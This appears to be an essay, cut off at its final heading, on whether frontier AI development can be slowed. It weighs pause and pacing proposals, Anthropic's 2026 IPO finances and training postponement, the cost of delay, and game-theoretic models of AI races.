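# Whether AI development can realistically be slowed, given the size of the software industry and the investment in AI

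## What slowing AI development means and how to judge whether it is realistic

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. In practice, this concerns a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese companies compete with them.

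For years, most supporters of slowing AI development were academics and critics of the industry. In the summer of 2026, the idea gained support inside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition for an international framework to control the speed of development, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Axios also listed the obstacles: the most expensive infrastructure programme in history, a stock market with roughly 40% of its value linked to AI, and the fear that China would take the lead.

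The dispute is about future models, so a slowdown in this sense would leave existing products alone, though many people imagine it would mean switching off ChatGPT. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and customers could go on using today's models exactly as before.

### What AI progress runs on

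AI progress has five main inputs: compute, algorithms, researchers, data and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. A measure can slow progress only if it reduces at least one of these inputs or makes its use less efficient.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, has traditionally used the largest share of a training run's compute. Compute is the most physical input to AI development. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, at four to five years, and for a major upgrade to a chip factory at about two years. Outsiders can see data centres of that size and count the chips that go into them, which is why so many proposals to slow AI start with compute.

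Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability. 80,000 Hours compares compute to fuel and algorithms to the engine, because engineers can still build a more efficient engine if a government rations fuel. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model that rivaled the best American ones after reportedly using a fraction of the compute.

Researchers find better algorithms, so a company can slow its AI development by giving them other work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic did some of this in 2026. It had moved several dozen technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others.

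Data is harder to ration and may run short even if no one restricts it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, names data bottlenecks as one possible limit on capability growth. Another is that gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

AI systems that do research are the newest input and cause most of the alarm. According to IFP, they would have to master both software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If AI models become good enough at both, they can help build more capable models, which then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the other inputs don't feed back into themselves as directly. It is unclear whether this loop has already sped up AI progress. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new,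 steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

The inputs also depend on each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts this into two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *Y* is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. *C* is training compute, *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The constants β and λ are positive. In the first equation, better algorithms are equivalent to more compute. In the second, algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

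Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of the algorithms, which varies with $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. As *A* rises, that rate falls unless *E* rises too. Algorithms can keep improving by a steady percentage each year only if experimental compute keeps growing, and their growth rate is then λ/β times that of experimental compute. On this model, a government could therefore slow progress by stopping the stock of chips from growing, without taking existing chips away from anyone. Progress would slow through both terms, because training compute would grow less and the field would produce fewer new ideas per year relative to those it already has.

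The model's weak point is its explicit assumption that experimental compute is a good enough stand-in for everything that goes into algorithmic progress. It does not represent researchers, human or artificial, separately. If a large population of AI researchers could get much more out of each experiment, a limit on compute would slow progress less than the equations imply. Much of the disagreement about whether compute limits would work is about whether AI researchers could do this.

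### What people mean when they say "slow down"

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gave an early and deliberately broad definition of slowing AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It covers reducing the overall speed of development, such as through a fall in funding; shifting effort from riskier work to safer work; and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. People still use "slowing AI" for all of these, and for some things that may not slow development at all.

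A *pause* is a temporary full stop to a stated kind of work, and its effect depends almost entirely on which work it covers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a strict version in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Even this would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Anthropic adopted a much narrower pause in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model until January but continued smaller-scale research.

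*Pacing* means holding AI progress to a rate that safety work can keep up with, without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the term central to the 2026 debate. IFP fairly objects that it is vague enough to cover many different policies. IFP itself proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, setting thresholds, and steering a company's compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety research if it crosses one. 80,000 Hours usefully distinguishes checkpoints of this sort, which apply only when a model reaches some dangerous capability, from speed limits, which slow everyone from the start.

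AI progress could be paced and still be faster than it is now. IFP says that a paced form of automated research might still improve AI much faster than today. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' petition, says the same of the slowdown that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. They want to slow an acceleration that they expect but that may not have happened yet. Any claim about a slowdown therefore needs, as its baseline, a forecast of how fast AI would otherwise improve.

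People disagree about whether a pause or a slower pace is the better policy. The post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes stretching the amount of progress seen in 2025 over five to ten years, so that governments would not have to choose when to stop and restart. One commenter replied that the right speed is just as hard to choose, and that governments would find a pause simpler to enforce. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favours limits that regulators can adjust, partly because pausing too early and then restarting may leave no more time, or even less, in the period when time matters most. Ease of enforcement seems a strong argument for a pause in an emergency, but a weaker one for a policy that has to last for years.

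A *release delay* holds a finished model back from the public. It can reduce the developer's lead over competitors without slowing the developer's own progress, because it doesn't prevent staff from using the withheld model to build the next one. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in early June that Claude, its family of models, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, though the figure does not separate out Mythos.

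Finally, some people want a *ban* on one kind of system, with no date for lifting it. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* treats a long-term global moratorium as a different project from slowing, because a moratorium would need an international agreement and strict enforcement, possibly by force.

Any of these can be unilateral, when one company or country acts alone, or coordinated, when several act on shared terms. The petition's signatories say that competitive pressure keeps any single developer from going first. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in September that if the companies really want to slow down, they should do it without asking for permission, as ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reported. His objection has some force against companies that do nothing while they wait for a law, but it doesn't address the worry that a developer acting alone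 would lose its place to a less careful one and leave the field moving at much the same speed.

### Three tests of realism

A proposal to slow AI development is realistic only if it passes three tests: the necessary parties would agree to it (agreement), they would keep to it (compliance), and it would delay dangerous or very powerful capabilities (effect). Whether a slowdown would be good is a separate question.

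Judging whether companies and governments would agree to slow AI development requires evidence about their motives and power. Financial data can show how much money a delay would cost, but not whether anyone would accept that cost. Game theory can help work out when rivals would all hold back, given assumptions about what each stands to gain. Past decisions not to build feasible and attractive technologies show that restraint happens, but those technologies differed from AI in cost, secrecy and military value. Laws, votes and polls indicate which measures governments could pass. Executives' own statements are the weakest evidence, because a call for collective restraint is easy to make and may serve the caller's interests. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move"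 and suggested that it could be a commercial strategy as well as a safety effort.

Compliance depends largely on verification, the checks that let outsiders tell whether a party is keeping its word. Anthropic's postponed training run shows why this is difficult. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. Tech Trenches also concedes that the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and so believes that there was a real delay. A prospectus provides only weak verification, and only for companies that sell shares to the public. Other evidence about compliance comes from the record of treaties, the companies' own promises since 2023, and game theory, which can identify when a party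 would gain by cheating.

Public discussion most often skips the test of effect, which is how long a measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks and got a median delay of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because research would continue during the postponement, so most of the inputs to AI progress would keep growing. Models like this are almost the only way to estimate how much time a rule would gain, and their estimates are only as good as their assumptions about how the inputs combine. The effect also depends on how China would respond. If another country would reach the same capability a month after the United States, a year's American delay would postpone that capability by only a month.

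Measures that do well on one test tend to do badly on another. A company will readily agree to a short, voluntary delay that it designs for itself, but such a delay may do very little. A worldwide halt with inspectors in every large data centre would have a large effect, but it is much harder to imagine governments signing it. Whether AI development can realistically be slowed depends on whether some measure between these two passes all three tests.

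### Where people stand

Some people doubt that AI development will slow much, while others oppose slowing it at all. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, expects competition between companies and with China to prevent all but a slight slowdown, which Asianet Newsable quotes him comparing to a drop from "200 mph" to 195. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an interview that America should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, though he added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. President Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that it would let China catch up.

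Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that a pause that included China would address only the first reason, so he asks Amodei whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei would think a pause unwise even if it were possible.

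Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then push hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He disagrees with Amodei partly about how long a slowdown would need to last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Someone who expects safety research to need only another year or two has much less reason to insist on a treaty.

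In 2022, Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, though she thought the first guess ought to be "probably". She complained that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the option without thinking it through. They would attempt extraordinarily ambitious technical projects to make AI safe, she observed, but considered it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. She also suspected that they tended to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so assumed that a finite disincentive to building dangerous AI could not matter against the "omnipotent economic incentives" to build it. Those incentives are a large but finite amount of money, so one can ask how large they are.

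## How much money is invested in AI and what a delay would cost

According to totals in press reports, OpenAI and Anthropic have together agreed to spend about $1.65 trillion over the coming years, mostly on computing power. Most arguments that nobody can slow AI down start from numbers of that size. These numbers indicate how much depends on continued growth, but not what a delay would cost, which depends on how revenue, debts and share prices would change if new models arrived later.

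### The figures and how reliable they are

Anthropic's finances are better documented because it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and a company that lists in the United States has to publish a prospectus with audited annual accounts. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report on an early draft, says that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but the company still lost more than $8 billion on its operations. The figures for 2026 come from Anthropic itself, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site, marks those for the third quarter as unaudited. Revenue that quarter was reported as 47% higher than in the second quarter and about twelve times that of a year earlier.

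OpenAI is still private, so many of its figures come from anonymous sources. These include the revenue numbers in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

OpenAI and Anthropic both often quote a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, not money already booked. Companies calculate it in different ways. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone, according to company filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. OpenAI's run rate hardly moved in October and November. OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

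Sources differ on how much Anthropic has committed to spend. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay for chips and servers regardless of how its business does, and adds that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double this. That probably explains why HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* gives about $900 billion. Those payments run to 2045, with about half due by 2030 and about $70 billion due in the next twelve months. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic will spend $518 billion in the coming year, which is very hard to reconcile with the $70 billion figure and is probably a total for many years.

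| Figure | Amount | Kind of evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus | The Korea Times |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company statement, unaudited | *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company statement in a filing | Mint |
| Anthropic's spending commitments, to 2045 | About $900 billion | Press total | HeadTopics |
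| OpenAI's run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's valuation, latest funding round | $1.25 trillion | Press report | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's compute commitments, to the end of the decade | About $750 billion | Press report | Hindustan Times |

Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the company itself received about $79.4 billion of that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to put in another $26 billion through private placements. At the end of the first day, the company's market value was $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and others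 may receive later. The price fell below $83 within a week, then reached a record close of $121.04 on 3 December. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.6 trillion. That is roughly twenty times the run rate.

Some of the money is borrowed. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. High interest rates have made borrowing for new data centres more expensive, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). If AI earns less than investors expect, the International Monetary Fund fears what Yeni Şafak summarises as a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

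A government that slowed AI might set off that chain of events. In November the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, briefly fell more than 11% below its record, and AP attributes the swings mainly to AI shares. Such a fall affects pension savers as well as technology investors.

### Why the money makes delay costly

Fixed payments are the most direct pressure against a delay. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", in the words of a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. It also expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Over six weeks, that arrangement would cost about $4.3 billion, whether or not Anthropic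 trained anything on the chips.

Fixed payments alone could not force Anthropic to abandon a delay of a few months, because it has enough cash to make them for a while without new revenue. Mowshowitz calls this unspent cash the most striking new fact in the filing. At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised. The share sale takes the total above $200 billion, before subtracting what the company has spent since June. That is nearly three times the payments due over the next twelve months.

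OpenAI has less room for a delay. It loses far more money than Anthropic and ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to the Wall Street Journal report. If OpenAI paid its $750 billion in equal parts over the next four years, the $130 billion would cover about eight months of payments, not counting revenue or other costs.

Valuations add to the pressure not to slow down, because investors have paid in advance for growth. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, hopes of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic rested on a forecast of $190 to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, more than forty times its 2025 revenue. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair in early October, but lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed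 them on its finances.

Shareholders can't easily order Anthropic to speed up, however. Its founders together control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so unhappy investors can sell but can't outvote them. Investors can still put pressure on the company through the price at which it can next raise money. This pressure matters more to OpenAI, which hopes to list its own shares in 2027 and has lowered its latest fundraising goal from about $30 billion to about $20 billion, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

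Staff also have money at stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. They would lose money if a delay cut the share price, and staff might leave for a rival if the company let the price stay low. Still, many people in this position signed the petition for a slowdown, and some of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity.

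Customers probably put the strongest pressure on AI companies not to delay, because they can act within weeks. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and the company warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending. Customers also want the newest models, and more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported.

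Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. The company was still releasing models during that time, but customers liked several of them less.

### Whether size makes a slowdown impossible

Most software companies don't train frontier models. They buy access to them or use models that others have published for free. A rule about frontier training would deny these companies some future improvements, but it wouldn't regulate them. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) counted only five companies in the main contest in September 2025, all of them American. An American rule that bound those five would have covered most of the country's frontier training.

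The supply of computing power is similarly concentrated. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Anthropic's largest disclosed computing contracts are with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. A government could learn most of what it needed to know about Anthropic's compute from those six suppliers.

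A rule is easier to apply when it covers only a few companies, but that doesn't make them more willing to accept it, and a few rich companies may find it easier to organise against a rule than thousands of small ones. The rule might also have to cover more companies over time. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download are only about four months behind closed ones. If the leading companies paused for a year, others could catch up, and a rule that still covered only five companies would lose its effect.

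The companies would also keep earning during a slowdown. The chips that train a model can generally also run one, so a developer that did less research could use the spare capacity to serve customers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has agreed to buy, which suggests that customers would use at least part of that spare capacity.

The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. A developer that suddenly put much more capacity on the market would push prices down further, while its payments for chips stayed the same. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. If he is right, moving compute to customers would considerably reduce the financial loss from a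 delay. But usage has grown while models were improving quickly, and it might grow more slowly if their improvement slowed.

The journalist Reed Albergotti also argues that delay saves money, because each generation of models costs more than the one before. The premise seems sound. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, says that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a company that takes that step later can put off a very large bill. However, delay saves only money that a company hasn't already committed, which makes the argument stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so a six-week delay would save it little. A slowdown of two or three years would save much more, because companies could sign fewer new contracts.

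When a developer cuts its spending, its suppliers lose that revenue. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle both rely on OpenAI as a major customer. Developers and suppliers also own parts of each other, which complicates their interests. Google holds about 13% of Anthropic's shares and Amazon nearly 15%, according to Mint. If Anthropic spent a dollar less on Google's cloud, Google would lose a dollar of sales and, as a shareholder, gain a claim on about 13 cents of the savings. Google's lost profit would be less than a dollar because running the cloud costs money, but it would probably still lose more than it gained. Owning part of a developer therefore gives a supplier little reason to want it to spend less.

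Some kinds of slowdown would hurt chip makers much more than others. A rule that moved existing chips from research to serving customers might not reduce new orders much, whereas a limit on the total stock of chips would cut sales directly. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, warned that slower building of data centres could hold back AI development, future revenue and hence Anthropic's valuation (Zoller, 2026, *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*). Investors who doubt that the data centres will ever pay for themselves might welcome some restraint. Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA quoted by WGCU, attributes recent selling of AI shares to worries about a bubble, financing and the return on the investment.

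### What a six-week delay would cost

One can estimate the cost of a delay by supposing that it shifts a company's whole revenue curve to the right, so that every future sale happens later by the same amount. Let *R*(*t*) be the run rate at time *t*, in dollars a year, and let *d* be the delay in years. A delayed company earns at the rate *R*(*t* − *d*) instead of *R*(*t*). Over a period of *T* years, it loses

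$$L=\int_0^T \big[R(t)-R(t-d)\big]\,dt=\int_{T-d}^{T}R(t)\,dt-\int_{-d}^{0}R(t)\,dt\approx d\,\big[R(T)-R(0)\big]$$

The company misses the last six weeks of the original curve, when it would have earned the most, and instead repeats the six weeks before the period began, when it earned the least. Everything in between cancels out, so the loss is about the length of the delay multiplied by the rise in the run rate over the period.

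Suppose the company's annual revenue run rate would have risen in a straight line from $60 billion to $120 billion over a year, bringing in $90 billion. A six-week delay would lose it about $7 billion (6/52 of the $60 billion increase), or just under 8% of that year's revenue. That is a large sum, but it is less than a tenth of what Anthropic received from its share sale.

The loss depends on how fast revenue is rising, so two companies of the same size can lose very different amounts. By this measure, OpenAI would have lost almost nothing from a delay in October and November 2026, because its run rate was flat. A company that expects to keep growing for years loses more, because the gap between its starting and final run rates is wider. If the run rate in the example eventually reached $200 billion, the six-week delay would cost about $16 billion over the whole period of growth.

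The calculation also assumes that a six-week delay in training sets the business back six weeks, which may be far too pessimistic. If revenue slipped by only the two to three days that Lifland's model gives for Anthropic's postponement, the loss would be roughly $300 to $500 million by the same formula. However, much of any lost revenue would come straight out of profit. An ordinary company can usually buy less when it sells less, but Anthropic has fixed contracts and must pay for most of its compute either way.

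A company that delays alone could lose more than the formula predicts, because its customers may leave. Suppose that, on top of the six-week shift, it loses a tenth of its remaining sales to rivals for the whole year. Its total loss rises from about $7 billion to about $15 billion. In a coordinated delay, rivals would have no newer model to offer, so customers would have much less reason to switch.

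OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn of 2026 give a rough idea of how expensive it can be to disappoint customers. One person told the Wall Street Journal that the company's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion in revenue a month. The newspaper's sources blamed this in large part on the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. But the model can explain only some of the shortfall, because OpenAI released it on 17 November, after revenue had already been flat for about seven weeks, and Gupta reports that a billing error then gave many subscribers unintended discounts.

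If customers can easily leave a developer, they can also come back. Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model on 22 September, near the end of a disappointing quarter, and its run rate rose by $10 billion the following month. The new model may not explain the whole increase, but the increase suggests that a company a few months behind would be unlikely to lose its customers for good. A developer could treat much of the loss as temporary if it expected to catch up, but not if it fell further behind with every model.

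### What Anthropic told investors and how its shares moved

Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its public prospectus on 26 October, among more than 90 pages of risks. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also acknowledged its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings confirm that Anthropic thought a pause could hurt its business but are little help in estimating how much.

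Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it believes it will lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concludes that Anthropic will not limit the pace of its development unilaterally, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A company that considers recursive self-improvement necessary to its survival could easily afford a six-week delay, but would find it very hard to accept a lasting limit on automated research unless its rivals accepted it too.

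On 30 November Amodei announced that the postponement would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic's shares closed up about 16% at $106.45. AP reported the rise as 15.9%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) as 15.86%. Some reports give a smaller gain because they describe trading earlier in the day. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7%, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) recorded a price of $98.85, up 7.6% from the previous close of $91.88.

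Anthropic's shares may have risen that day for reasons other than the delay, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed it. Investors had known since October about a postponement of more than a month. The shares were also joining MSCI's global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track an index have to buy its new members, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Other AI companies' shares also rose sharply, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained more than 7%. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* adds two rumours as possible causes, one about a coming announcement on encryption and the other about strong revenue in November.

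Even if the postponement had a real cost, it would have been nearly impossible to detect in Anthropic's market value. An investor who discounts future profits at 10% a year would value a company a little over 1% lower if all of those profits arrived six weeks late. For Anthropic, that was about $14 billion, while its market value rose by about $190 billion that day for all reasons combined. At most, we can conclude that investors did not treat the postponement as a disaster.

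Investors may take an industry-wide slowdown much harder. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS. Investors also seem to worry about demand for chips whenever one large customer falters. Overnight after the report on OpenAI's stalled revenue, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 5% and Anthropic's fell 3.2%. Anthropic's may have fallen less because it competes directly with OpenAI and stood to gain from its trouble, whereas Nvidia had one of its biggest customers earning less than planned.

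## What game theory says about companies and countries that race

A company that delays a model alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses much less if they delay too. In July 2026, Axios called this position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If that is right, any agreement to slow down is unstable from the start, because each party would gain by cheating whatever the others did. In a very similar game, the assurance game, two rivals can both hold back out of self-interest. Much of the theory of AI races is about which of these games developers are playing.

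### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
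| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing its choice alone.

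Game theorists have names for the four payoffs: the temptation *T* for racing alone (5 here), the reward *R* for mutual restraint (3), the punishment *P* for mutual racing (1) and the sucker's payoff *S* for holding back alone (0). *T* is larger than *R* in a prisoner's dilemma and smaller than *R* in an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the following payoffs for a race between two states, with A's payoff first.

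| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A should hold back too, because racing alone brings only 2. If B races, A does better to race as well. The game therefore has two equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Reassurance can be enough to get both to hold back in an assurance game. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

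Which game applies depends on whether a player would rather win the race alone than have nobody race. A player would probably rather win if it thinks AI is fairly safe, but not if it thinks a reckless winner could easily lose control of its own system and die along with everyone else.

Some players may not want mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race in which two developers earned 2 points each per round if both were unsafe and 1 each if both were safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and nobody in it has a reason to negotiate, but in this race the danger accumulated over the rounds. Over the whole race, two developers who were always safe could expect 59 points, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would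 be better off safe, even though unsafe work still earns more in each round.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Grace made the best-known argument that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and a player with more weapons than its rival takes all ten units of the rival's wealth. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In that case, building is a mistake whatever the rival does, so having a rival is no reason to race.

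Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units. If they survive, a lone builder takes ten units from its rival.

| Grace's game with a 50% risk | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player that builds alone gives up one unit and then has equal chances of gaining or losing ten, so on average it loses one unit. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does.

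If the probability is *p* instead of 50%, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* and nobody building is worth 0, so a player whose rival holds back will also hold back if *p* is above 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so the player builds unless *p* is above 90%. With these payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and an assurance game between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, each player does better by holding back, whatever the rival does.

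Few people think the chance of disaster is close to 45%. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys that Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 5 to 10%. But Grace made up the payoffs to illustrate the argument, and she points out that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If disaster means a loss of 100 units and the other payoffs stay the same, a player stops wanting to build alone at a risk of about 8%. If the loss is 1,000 units, the threshold is below 1%. A player can therefore think disaster is unlikely and still not want to win recklessly.

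According to Grace, friends who favour racing reply that if there is even a small chance of surviving, and the other side would build AI anyway and has worse values or less sense, then the whole future depends on who wins. She tested this in a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AI carried a 7% risk of doom, the rival put everything into speed, and half of each player's safety work also protected the other. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the rival's victory safer was worth more than winning. That result depends on the rival using the safety research, which a rival in a hurry may not do.

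Disagreement about the risk is a harder problem for her argument. Suppose A puts the risk at 50% and B at 10%, with the original payoffs. B builds regardless of what A does. A can predict this, so it builds too, because its payoff is −6 if it builds and −10 if it doesn't. One sceptic is enough to start a race, even though both players would have preferred that nobody built anything. Grace's remedy is information. She notes that people everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty because they know it is a bad idea. Information would work the same way for AI only if it convinced the sceptics in time.

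### Why states might not want to win

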